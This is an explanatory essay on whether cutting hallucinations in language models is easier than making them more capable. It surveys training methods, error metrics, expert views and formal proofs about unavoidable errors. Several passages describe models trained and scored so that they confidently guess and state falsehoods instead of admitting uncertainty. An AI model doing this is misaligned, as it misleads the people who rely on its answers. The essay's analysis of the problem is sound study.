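# Is reducing errors in language models an easier problem than making them more capable?

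## What the claim compares and what it assumes

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which fragment of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models. They write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. In 2023, a US federal judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 after a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief that cited more than six nonexistent court cases. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, which recounts the case, says people usually treat such errors as a technical fault that developers will eventually fix, while many machine-learning experts think the models are doing what their training prepared them to do.

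Some researchers and company heads hold that making language models accurate and able to check themselves is ordinary engineering, and that making them more capable is harder. Their opponents reply that the errors come from how the models work, or that accuracy cannot be improved separately from capability.

### How developers make a model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network processes a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no statement in this text is labeled true or false; the network only gets examples of fluent language. The resulting model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may answer, add several more questions, or remark that the question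 is important, since all of these follow questions in ordinary writing (Goldberg, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2023).

Post-training turns this into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, people write instructions and good responses to them, and the model learns to reproduce the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. The scores can come from people who choose between two answers, or from an automatic check where the task allows one. The RLHF Book's current teaching outline, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, lists instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.

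### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

Suppose someone asks a model for the title of the spin-off film about the *Star Wars* character Han Solo. The model can correctly answer *Solo*, give a wrong title such as *The Kessel Run*, or say that it does not know. The wrong title is a hallucination, which is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Saying "I don't know" is an abstention. Factual accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so the wrong title and the abstention both score zero.

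Accuracy alone can hide a large difference in error rates. OpenAI published an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was two percentage points more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

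Sources define "hallucination rate" differently, so each figure needs its definition. OpenAI's post divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives 75% and 26% here. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. Applied to the same SimpleQA results, that formula gives about 99% and 33%. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, but not how often it fails to give the right one.

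To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. The confidence threshold is the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *c* points, the threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 50% when *c* is 1 and 75% when *c* is 3. With no penalty, it is zero, so a model gets the best score by always guessing.

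A system may also catch a mistake after making it. In self-checking, a model assesses or revises its own output, with or without outside information. A verifier is any model, program or person that judges whether an output is correct. A system's generation-verification gap is how much better it judges answers than produces them. For example, a model has this gap if it cannot recall *Solo* but reliably rejects *The Kessel Run*. Grounding is the support a statement has from a source the model received or found, such as an encyclopedia entry on the film.

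### Three versions of the claim

"Errors are the easier problem" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

The weak version of the claim is that developers can reduce errors while capability stays the same. The SimpleQA figures come close to demonstrating this, since the share of correct answers hardly changed and the share of false ones fell by about two thirds. But the evidence is narrow because it compares two different products on short questions, and the 49-point fall in errors came with a 51-point rise in abstentions. A user who wanted the title of the film would get a false answer less often but would be no more likely to get the right one.

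The comparative version says that cutting errors takes less time, money or invention than raising capability. It treats errors as a tractable problem, which known methods can probably solve with predictable effort and no new scientific idea. This version is much harder to test because errors and capability have no common unit. No benchmark settles whether halving a model's wrong answers is a bigger step than doubling the length of the tasks it can finish. The comparison also depends on how much effort has gone into each problem. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Alberto Romero took the simplicity of OpenAI's findings as a sign that the industry had spent too little on the question because it put competition first. If he is right, slow progress on errors could result from neglect as easily as from difficulty.

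The strong version is that engineering alone will reduce errors to the level of a careful expert, who is sometimes wrong but checks, and admits ignorance. Reducing errors could well be easier than making models more capable, even if errors never fall that low. Errors could also fall that low but take so much effort to reduce that the comparative version is false.

### Why the yardstick has changed

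In the years of GPT-3 and GPT-4, it was natural to compare reducing errors with producing work of human quality, because models could not yet do either. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner roughly matched GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, he put Claude 3 Opus at about 60% and people with doctorates in the relevant field at about 80%. Since models were still some way below human level, it made sense to say that producing expert work was the hard part and that checking it would be a finishing step.

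Models now match experts on many tasks but still state falsehoods. If matching experts is still the measure of capability, then on those tasks the supposedly harder problem was solved first. This counts against the claim that reducing errors is easier, though perhaps not decisively, since the order in which two problems are solved depends on how much funding each received. A more informative comparison is between reducing errors and raising general capability, meaning the range and difficulty of tasks that a model can do at its best, as summarised by broad benchmarks. General capability is still rising, so its rate of improvement can be compared with progress in reducing errors.

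The words "at its best" in that definition separate capability from reliability, which is how consistently a model succeeds at tasks it is able to do. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of three is capable of solving it but not reliable. Some of the best-known measures mix the two. For example, a time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. A model can lengthen its horizon either by learning to do harder tasks or by making fewer mistakes. When the gain comes from fewer mistakes, what people count as rising capability is error reduction.

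### The five premises

The claim, in its more ambitious versions, depends on five premises.

1. Much error is unwarranted guessing, not missing knowledge. If models erred mainly because they lacked the facts, the way to fewer wrong answers would be to give them more knowledge, and the supposedly separate problem would fold back into capability.
2. Models carry a usable signal of when they are wrong. *AI Craftsmanship*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the point with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which sometimes fills unclear audio with plausible invention. A human transcriber writes "[inaudible]". The post's argument is that the information for such a mark already exists inside the model, and that the plain-text output throws it away.
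3. Training can make models act on that signal at acceptable cost. The cost to watch is the number of right answers that disappear along with the wrong ones.
4. Checking an answer is easier than producing it.
5. The errors that remain are few enough for real use. How few that is depends on the use. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will*, spoke to Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who has AI systems invent South Asian recipes and for whom one false ingredient can spoil the dish, and to the president of Jasper AI, a startup whose tools marketing firms use to write pitches, who called hallucinations "an added bonus" because his customers got ideas from them.

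If only the premises about guessing, signals and training held, the result would be a model that declines to answer more often. For the model to replace the wrong title with the right one, checking must also be easy, or the model must have a source to consult.

### The case that errors are an engineering problem

In a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave an early and detailed account of why models guess. According to The Decoder's summary, he distinguished wrong guesses from what he called pattern completion, where a model fails to express uncertainty, goes along with a false premise or continues its own earlier mistake.

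His explanation concerns supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the training examples include the question about the Han Solo film, with the answer *Solo*. If the pretraining text contained that fact, the model learns to report what it has stored. If it did not, the model learns to supply a title whether or not it has one stored. The people writing the examples cannot tell these cases apart, because they do not know what the model has stored. Goldberg, who restated the argument at greater length, wrote that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the model's own attempts. Invented titles are usually wrong, so they lose points over many questions, and the model gradually learns to answer from stored knowledge or abstain. Schulman added that, at least for simple questions, models already seem able to estimate whether they have the answer.

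Neither man presented this as a complete method. Goldberg noted that reinforcement learning can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if it never does so. Developers therefore have to train it first on written examples of abstaining, after which it may abstain far too often. He suggested a high score for right answers, a medium-low one for abstentions and a strongly negative one for wrong answers, but said this was not easy to get right. Schulman's list of open problems included long answers that mix true and false statements, a scoring model that predicted which of two answers people would prefer but not by how much, and raters who approve of whatever sounds convincing.

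A reader of Goldberg's post also objected to the mechanism, pointing to OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In that paper, models given only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than models that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another reader answered that the difference was small and held only for the largest model. On this evidence, the argument explains how training could give models a habit of guessing, but not how much of their error comes from that habit.

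In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 could use only some hundreds of tokens coherently when working through a problem, which he likened to a few minutes of human thought. To work for the equivalent of months, a model would have to notice its mistakes and recover from them. He thought "perhaps a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) would teach it to do so, since it already had most of the raw abilities. He drew an analogy to the board game Hex, where researchers had found that extra computation during play could substitute for extra computation in training. His argument supports the view that self-correction is a modest addition. It also weakens the comparison somewhat, because he counted self-correction among the main routes to higher capability. If self-correction is what makes long tasks possible, then reducing errors and increasing capability are partly the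 same problem, and it makes less sense to ask which is easier.

OpenAI's 2025 post moves the blame from the models to the tests. Most benchmarks reward accuracy alone, so developers who want a high rank build models that guess. The post calls its remedy a "straightforward fix": penalise confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty, and do so in the main benchmarks, since a few specialised tests on the side would change little. It rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, on the ground that a model can always abstain. (The research paper behind the post, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, includes a theorem that ties hallucination to the difficulty of telling valid statements from invalid ones.)

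OpenAI also says in the post that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, and that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one with some Māori has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. I think this example suggests that a model can avoid errors without being very capable, but also that avoiding them can get harder as it learns more.

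The judgement models have to make may get harder as they become more capable, because learning more also leaves them with more things they only partly know. The company also sounds less confident than its remedy would suggest. In the same post, it calls hallucination "stubbornly hard to fully solve" and acknowledges that GPT-5 still hallucinates, though less often, especially when it reasons before answering.

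Romero made the engineering case by arguing that looking for another technology that does not hallucinate would replace a "bounded engineering problem" with an "unbounded scientific problem", since nobody can buy a flash of insight. This is a reasonable argument about invention, but it does not establish the strong version of the claim, and Romero did not think it did. He expected errors to persist wherever a question differs from anything in the training data. His example was a familiar riddle in which a surgeon turns out to be the injured boy's mother. When someone rewrites it so that the mother has died and the surgeon is plainly the father, models still give a clever answer. A model cannot abstain on a question it has mistaken for a familiar one. Romero also doubted that companies would rush to adopt scoring rules that expose the flaws in their products.

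### The case that errors are built in

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien in 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable". She said that a language model models how likely different strings of words are, and that it makes up everything it writes and is correct only by chance. She therefore attributed the problem to a mismatch between the technology and what people want to use it for. In her slides from that September, *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023), she asks when synthetic text is appropriate at all.

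Models answer some kinds of question correctly almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with "by chance." A more defensible reading is that nothing in next-word prediction refers to truth, though this is less true of reinforcement learning that rewards checked answers than of pretraining. Bender also conceded that tuning could make models right more often, which is most of what the weak version of the claim says. Her stronger point is that the remaining failures would probably be obscure ones that a reader is less likely to notice. If so, a falling error rate could overstate the gain in safety, and a count of the remaining errors would not be enough to support the premise that they are few enough for real use.

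Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, blames the errors on missing models of the world. His examples in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* are a pet chicken called Henrietta, which a chatbot wrongly said he owned, and a faulty AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer. Marcus says the systems know which words predict other words but do not know what a nationality is. A companion essay, *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, extends the argument to chess and calls the inability to build and update a model of the world arguably more fundamental than failures of reasoning. The economist Brad DeLong still held much the same view in 2026, when he wrote in *Please* that post-training polishes the tendency to make things up without curing it.

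This argument, if sound, weakens the claim more than Bender's does, because a system with no model of the facts would seem to have nothing to check its sentences against. But it holds only if language models lack such a model almost entirely. A language model with a patchy representation of the world might still detect, in many cases, that its answer is poorly supported, and experiments can test whether it does.

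Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a model which writes token by token risks leaving the set of correct answers at every step, so longer answers are less likely to be correct. In the same posts, reproduced in Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs always err"), he wrote that training can reduce this risk but that eliminating it would take a model that does not generate text this way. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might correct itself. Like Bender, LeCun accepts that errors can become less frequent but denies that they can reach zero. Zero errors is a higher bar than the strong version sets, since careful experts also make mistakes.

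Some of the disagreement is only apparent. *AI Craftsmanship* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that hallucination is all a language model does, but that the assistant built on top of it has a hallucination problem which "we should fix". Both claims can be true, because developers can suppress most of the effects of a pretrained model's tendency in the product.

Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, doubted how far engineers can suppress these errors. In April 2024 he said that getting to 90% of a solution is very fast, that the last 10% is usually the hard part that really matters, and that closing this gap with generative AI felt "much more fickle" than a normal engineering problem (quoted in Willison, 2024). He allowed that he might just be unfamiliar with the technology, and he was talking about one product built on the models of that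 time. His complaint still bears on whether reducing errors is an engineering problem, because an engineer can normally trace a fault to a part and repair it, whereas Marlinspike had a black box at the centre of his product.

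## Which errors a trained model cannot avoid

Bender and LeCun argued informally that language models are bound to make errors, and since 2023 several papers have offered proofs. The proofs differ in their definitions of error and their assumptions about the model and its training, so some matter a good deal to the engineering claim and others hardly matter.

### Writing as a sorting problem

A model can learn falsehoods from false text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked whether it would still make errors if all its training text were true. To answer this, they compared writing with a simpler task, sorting texts into valid and invalid ones, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), which grew out of OpenAI's 2025 preprint.

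Let *X* be a finite set of plausible texts, divided into the valid texts, *V*, and the errors, *E*. These sets contain |*V*| and |*E*| texts. The training data come from a source that produces text *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and never produces an error. After pretraining, the model writes *x* with probability *q*(*x*). Its error rate, *err*, is the probability that it writes an error, which is the sum of *q*(*x*) over all texts in *E*.

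In the sorting task, a referee tosses a coin. On heads the referee draws a valid text from the source, and on tails picks one of the errors, all with equal probability. The sorter has to say which kind it is looking at. A language model can do this without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts *x* as valid if *q*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*| and otherwise rejects it. Let *m* be its misclassification rate, the share of texts it sorts wrongly. The theorem is then:

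*err* ≥ 2 × *m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The first correction, |*V*|/|*E*|, is small whenever there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The second, *δ*, is the absolute difference between how often the model generates the texts it accepts and how often the source produces them.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a sorter can make. The first is accepting an error. Each error comes up in the sorting task with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the sorter accepts only text that the model writes with a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to *err* as to *m*.

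Now suppose the sorter rejects some valid texts, which the source produces with total probability *b*. They add *b*/2 to *m*, because the coin lands heads half the time. By the definition of *δ*, the model must write rejected texts with probability at least *b* − *δ*. Little of this probability can come from valid texts, since each rejected text has probability at most 1/|*E*| and the valid ones together have at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest comes from errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

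The bound is nearly exact in the case of a single birthday. Ignoring leap years, there are 365 possible dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. Because it rejects every date, including the right one, *m* is 1/2 and *δ* is zero. By the theorem, its error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, which is almost the same.

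The preprint concludes that generating valid text is in some sense harder than judging validity. This only weakly supports the premise that checking an answer is easier than producing it. The theorem uses the model's own probabilities to judge validity, and it shows only that a model that judges poorly must also generate poorly. In the example of the unknown birthday, the model fails at both tasks because it lacks the information that both require.

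### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. No pattern connects them, so knowing a million of them does not help with the next. In the paper's model of such facts, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of candidates. The training data consist of *N* examples, each with a question and either its correct answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once. Let *s* be the number of singletons divided by *N*, and let *k* be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

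*err* ≥ *s* − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

An estimate due to Alan Turing links the facts that appear only once in the training data to how often the model errs. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only that once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. In the same way, *s* estimates how often a new question will concern someone whose birthday was missing from the training data.

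For those people the sorter can do no better than chance. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Nothing in the training data depends on a missing birthday, so the result is the same if the referee picks the date after training. Suppose the sorter accepts a third of the candidate dates. It then has a two-thirds chance of rejecting the right date, and on average it accepts a third of the wrong ones. These two error rates average one half, as they would for any other share. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at least roughly *s*, and the sorting theorem turns this into a bound on *err*.

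In an example from Kalai and colleagues, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in pretraining, so the model should err on at least about 20% of birthday facts. How close this minimum is to 20% depends on the amount of data. With a billion examples, the terms in *k* and *N* each subtract roughly half a percentage point, which leaves about 19% if *δ* is zero. With a million, the term in *N* alone subtracts almost 12 points. Kalai and colleagues also construct a learner whose error rate is close to *s*, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum under these assumptions.

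The model may well memorise the 20% of birthdays it has read only once. Its errors fall instead on people it has never read about. The bound assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Users should see fewer errors if they ask only about film stars, and many more if they ask about their neighbours.

Country capitals all appear many times in the training data, so *s* is zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate. Models do in fact rarely get them wrong. Spelling is easy because it follows regularities that a model can learn from examples and apply to new sentences, so the sorter can tell valid text from misspelled text and *m* stays low.

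Invented references fit this account less well. Books and articles appear on authors' web pages, in indexes and in other people's bibliographies, so few of them should be singletons, yet false references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. The court cases that ChatGPT invented for the New York lawyer probably don't fit either, since courts and legal databases repeat the names of real cases. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

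Letter counting is a clearer case of an error caused by a poor model. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found the single D. Greater capability would not have helped with the missing birthday, but here a more capable model avoided the error, which supports the view that accuracy and capability cannot be separated.

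### Why an assistant can escape the bound

The argument now depends on *δ*, because a model with a large *δ* can have a low error rate whatever the value of *s*. Pretraining keeps *δ* small. It adjusts the model to make real text as probable as possible, and one way to do this is to scale the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down. If the model produced these texts too often or too rarely, rescaling would improve its score, so training tends to remove the mismatch in any model flexible enough to make the change.

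The papers describe a small *δ* as a weak form of calibration. This form compares how often the model writes something with how often the training source does, which is not quite the everyday sense of confidence that matches accuracy. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure could match its confidence to its accuracy perfectly and still have a large *δ*, because it abstains far more often than the text it learned from.

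Suppose, for example, that "I don't know" counts as a valid reply to the birthday question, the training source always gives the date, and the model always abstains. The model then never states a falsehood. Abstention is its only reply above the threshold, and the model always gives that reply while the source never does, so *δ* is 1. Twice the misclassification rate is also 1, so the two terms cancel. The bound is then below zero and rules out no error rate.

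Adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not have the same effect. People write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, which has little to do with whether the model will lack it. If a fifth of the replies in the text are abstentions, a model that matches the text will abstain a fifth of the time, on birthdays it has memorised as well as ones it has never seen. Schulman found the same problem in supervised fine-tuning.

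The preprint therefore says that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", which have only been pretrained. Its counterexample to any wider claim is a program that looks up stored answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". The preprint also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. That loss of calibration would be expected in a model moving away from its training text, but it does not show that the model made fewer errors.

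The program with the database proves that a system can avoid false answers, but it can answer only a fixed list of questions and some arithmetic. A useful assistant has to answer questions that nobody listed in advance, and the theorem doesn't establish how many right answers such an assistant must give up to avoid wrong ones.

### Where the bound came from

The argument about singletons comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Their example is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests words should treat such sentences as likely, because people often write them. But a program that makes up such sentences will nearly always write something false. Predicting text well can therefore conflict with writing truthfully, even when the training text contains no errors. If half of all such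 statements appeared exactly once in training, a calibrated model would invent about half of the ones it produced.

Kalai and Vempala assumed that training documents are independent, contain only true statements and hold at most one arbitrary fact each. They also assumed that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. Their bound depends heavily on the last assumption. If Alexa ate the same lunch every day, a model could infer Tuesday's sandwich from Monday's, and the bound would weaken. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without an extra assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts, the bound also loses its force once the training corpus is large enough compared with the pool of unseen statements.

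The 2023 analysis left out both prompts and abstentions, which the later theorem added. Its title is stronger than its conclusion. Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, since further training can reduce it, though this makes the model less calibrated. They add that the bound gives no reason to expect errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic, or on facts that appear repeatedly. For repeated facts, they suggest that a model could consult a database when it answers, even one built entirely from its own training data.

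### The proof that every model errs somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no architecture, training method or dataset can eliminate hallucination. Their proof adapts the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

A table could have a row for every possible language model, including each model at every stage of its training, and a column for every possible question, with each cell holding that model's answer to that question. If the correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on down the diagonal, then every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to question n is instead defined to differ from the answers of models 1 through n,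 every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof assumes that the models are computable, meaning that each always finishes and returns an output, and that they learn about the truth only from examples of questions and answers. It also requires them to cope with any computable truth, which limits the proof's relevance. The proof constructs its "truth" solely to contradict the models in the table, and nothing suggests that the facts of geography or medicine have that form. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one. At most, this shows that a given model fails on some task, possibly one that nobody would ever set.

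They acknowledge that the theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from another source, such as a search engine or a database, and that a model does not hallucinate if it never answers. They add that any answer a model gives to a question outside its training data would be wrong under some possible version of the truth. That is correct, but it also applies to any person who answers a question they have not already seen answered.

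Their definition of hallucination is also very broad, since it covers every failure to produce the correct output. One of their examples is listing every string of a given length made from two characters, which takes exponentially longer as the length increases. Failure at this task reflects a limit on computation and has little to do with plausible falsehoods. A model could avoid any falsehood by saying that the list is too long.

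*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This does not follow, because errors can be infinite in number and still very rare. Suppose question 1 comes up with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it errs less than once per million questions asked.

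Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) formalize this observation in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove that a suitable training method can push the probability of an error arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the truth is and whatever questions people ask. They assume that the training questions come from the same distribution as the later ones, that the training answers are all acceptable, and that there is enough data. Their theorem is compatible with the diagonal result, which still holds.

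The method in the proof needs an enormous amount of data because it memorises every question with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. The amount grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, the formula gives more than 10^30 examples. Suzuki and colleagues do not propose building such a system, but they show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about the structure of language.

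The paper's memoriser needs so much data only because a blank reply counts as an error. If a blank counted as an abstention, the program would never state a falsehood, even after a single example, though it would be useless. It would need the impossible amount of data only to answer nearly every question correctly.

This also fits the singleton bound. As training covers more of what people ask, fewer facts remain unseen and *s* falls towards zero, though it may fall very slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Collecting more text may therefore leave a model with about as many gaps, but in more obscure places.

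### What it costs to say only true things

Another group of results starts from a game that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied in 1967. A teacher has one of many possible worlds in mind and reveals only true statements about it, one at a time, so that every true statement eventually appears. In Gold's version, the learner must work out which world it is in, and Dana Angluin later showed that this is impossible for most collections of worlds. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner only has to reach a point after which everything new it says is true. They proved that this is possible for any countable collection of worlds that each have infinitely many truths.

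A toy case shows how both results can hold. Let the statements be whole numbers. In one world, every whole number is true. Every other world has a floor, so that only the numbers from −1 up are true, or only those from −2 up, and so on. A learner who has seen 5, −3 and 12 can keep naming larger positive numbers forever without being wrong, but it will leave out negative numbers that may well be true. If it tries −4, it risks being wrong, because true examples alone can never rule out a floor at the lowest number seen so far.

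The cautious learner gives up breadth, the ability to produce the full range of true statements. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas found that generation with breadth is harder than ordinary generation, and in some cases as hard as identifying the world. According to the OpenAI preprint's summary of this work, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

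The dilemma is real, but these results don't establish how much breadth a truthful model must lose. They describe what happens eventually, after an unlimited number of examples, and a model that left out only a few obscure truths would still lack full breadth. The strong version of the engineering claim requires a model as reliable as a careful human expert. Human experts also lack full breadth, so such a model could leave out many truths and still meet that standard.

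Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use the same game to study whether a program can detect hallucination. The detector receives the teacher's true statements and can check whether the model would produce any particular statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement. They prove that a detector can do this for exactly those collections of worlds in which a learner could identify the world.

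One direction of the proof is simple, because a learner that has identified the world can check each of the model's statements against it. For the other direction, the learner treats each candidate world as a language model and runs the detector on it. The teacher's examples eventually rule out worlds that lack some true statement, and the detector rules out those that contain false ones. The learner then picks the first world on its list that passes both tests.

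In the toy case, the model will name any whole number. The teacher reveals only numbers no lower than −1 until the detector reports an error, as it must if the floor is −1. The teacher then reveals −2 and waits for the detector to report an error again, and so on without end. Every whole number appears at some point, so there is no floor and the model never errs, yet the detector reports an error infinitely many times.

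The result changes completely if the teacher also shows false statements and marks them as false, because the detector then only needs to check whether the model would produce any of them. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection of worlds. They take the proof as theoretical support for training with human feedback, which supplies examples of bad answers as well as good ones.

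Developers already have labelled errors in the answers that raters reject or that fail automatic tests. The impossibility result therefore applies to a detector trained only on true text, and a developer who wants a better one needs labelled errors. The theorem does not specify how many labels are needed or what happens when some of them are wrong. It also concerns only whether a model ever produces a false statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open the more practical question of whether a detector could identify when errors exceed some tolerable rate.

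### Which limits bear on the engineering claim

The diagonal argument has almost no bearing on whether reducing errors is easier than increasing capability. It applies to every computable problem-solver, so it limits capability as much as accuracy. It would also hold for a model that gave one wrong answer in a billion, an error rate low enough to satisfy even the strong version of the claim.

The singleton bound matters much more. It shows that a model pretrained on true text will still invent arbitrary facts, and that a larger or more capable model still won't know a birthday it has never read. The remaining options are to give the model a source or teach it to abstain. Both look like engineering problems, and the weak version of the claim requires only abstention. According to the results on breadth, a model that abstains may also withhold some true answers, and experiments are needed to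 find out how many.

The premise that models carry a usable signal of when they are wrong holds in at least one idealised case. To show that their bound is nearly tight, Kalai and colleagues construct a learner that puts all its probability on one date when it has memorised a birthday, and spreads it evenly over every date when it has not. Its probabilities therefore distinguish memorised answers from guesses, but it still guesses because it imitates text whose writers knew the answer. Real networks store facts less neatly, and only measurement can show how much of this signal they retain.

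## Not knowing an answer and not admitting it

A model that has never read a person's birthday can't supply it, but it can say it doesn't know. A wrong answer to a factual question usually involves two failures: the model lacks the fact, and it answers anyway. The first premise of the engineering claim is that many errors come from the second failure. If so, a model that stopped guessing would be wrong far less often, even without learning any new facts.

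Testing the premise requires counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, for models that differ in factual knowledge and in their tendency to guess. AA-Omniscience does this, and its results cover several generations of models from the same companies.

### How the test works

The first version of the *AA-Omniscience* test (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team tried them on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The model being tested has no search tool or documents, and its instructions say that admitting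 ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

A second model then grades each response. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, the right answer is 24.8. A response of "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model responds that it is not certain of the value, the response counts as not attempted. So does a response that admits ignorance and then names two possible answers, even if one is right.

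Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, the hallucination rate and a net score. As before, the hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers. The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%.

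None of these is the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, but the first two give it:

wrong answers = hallucination rate × (100% − accuracy)

The formula multiplies the share of questions the model fails to get right by how often it gives a wrong answer in those cases, so reducing either one reduces the error.

When the test launched in November 2025, GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%, so it was wrong on about 31%. GPT-5 would have been wrong on about 29% of questions, two fifths fewer, if it had kept its own accuracy but had Opus's hallucination rate. To get the same reduction only by knowing more, without guessing less often, it would have needed an accuracy of about 64%. OpenAI's flagship of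 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, reached 63% on the same version of the test. By this measure, guessing less often would have reduced GPT-5's errors about as much as a year's growth in knowledge.

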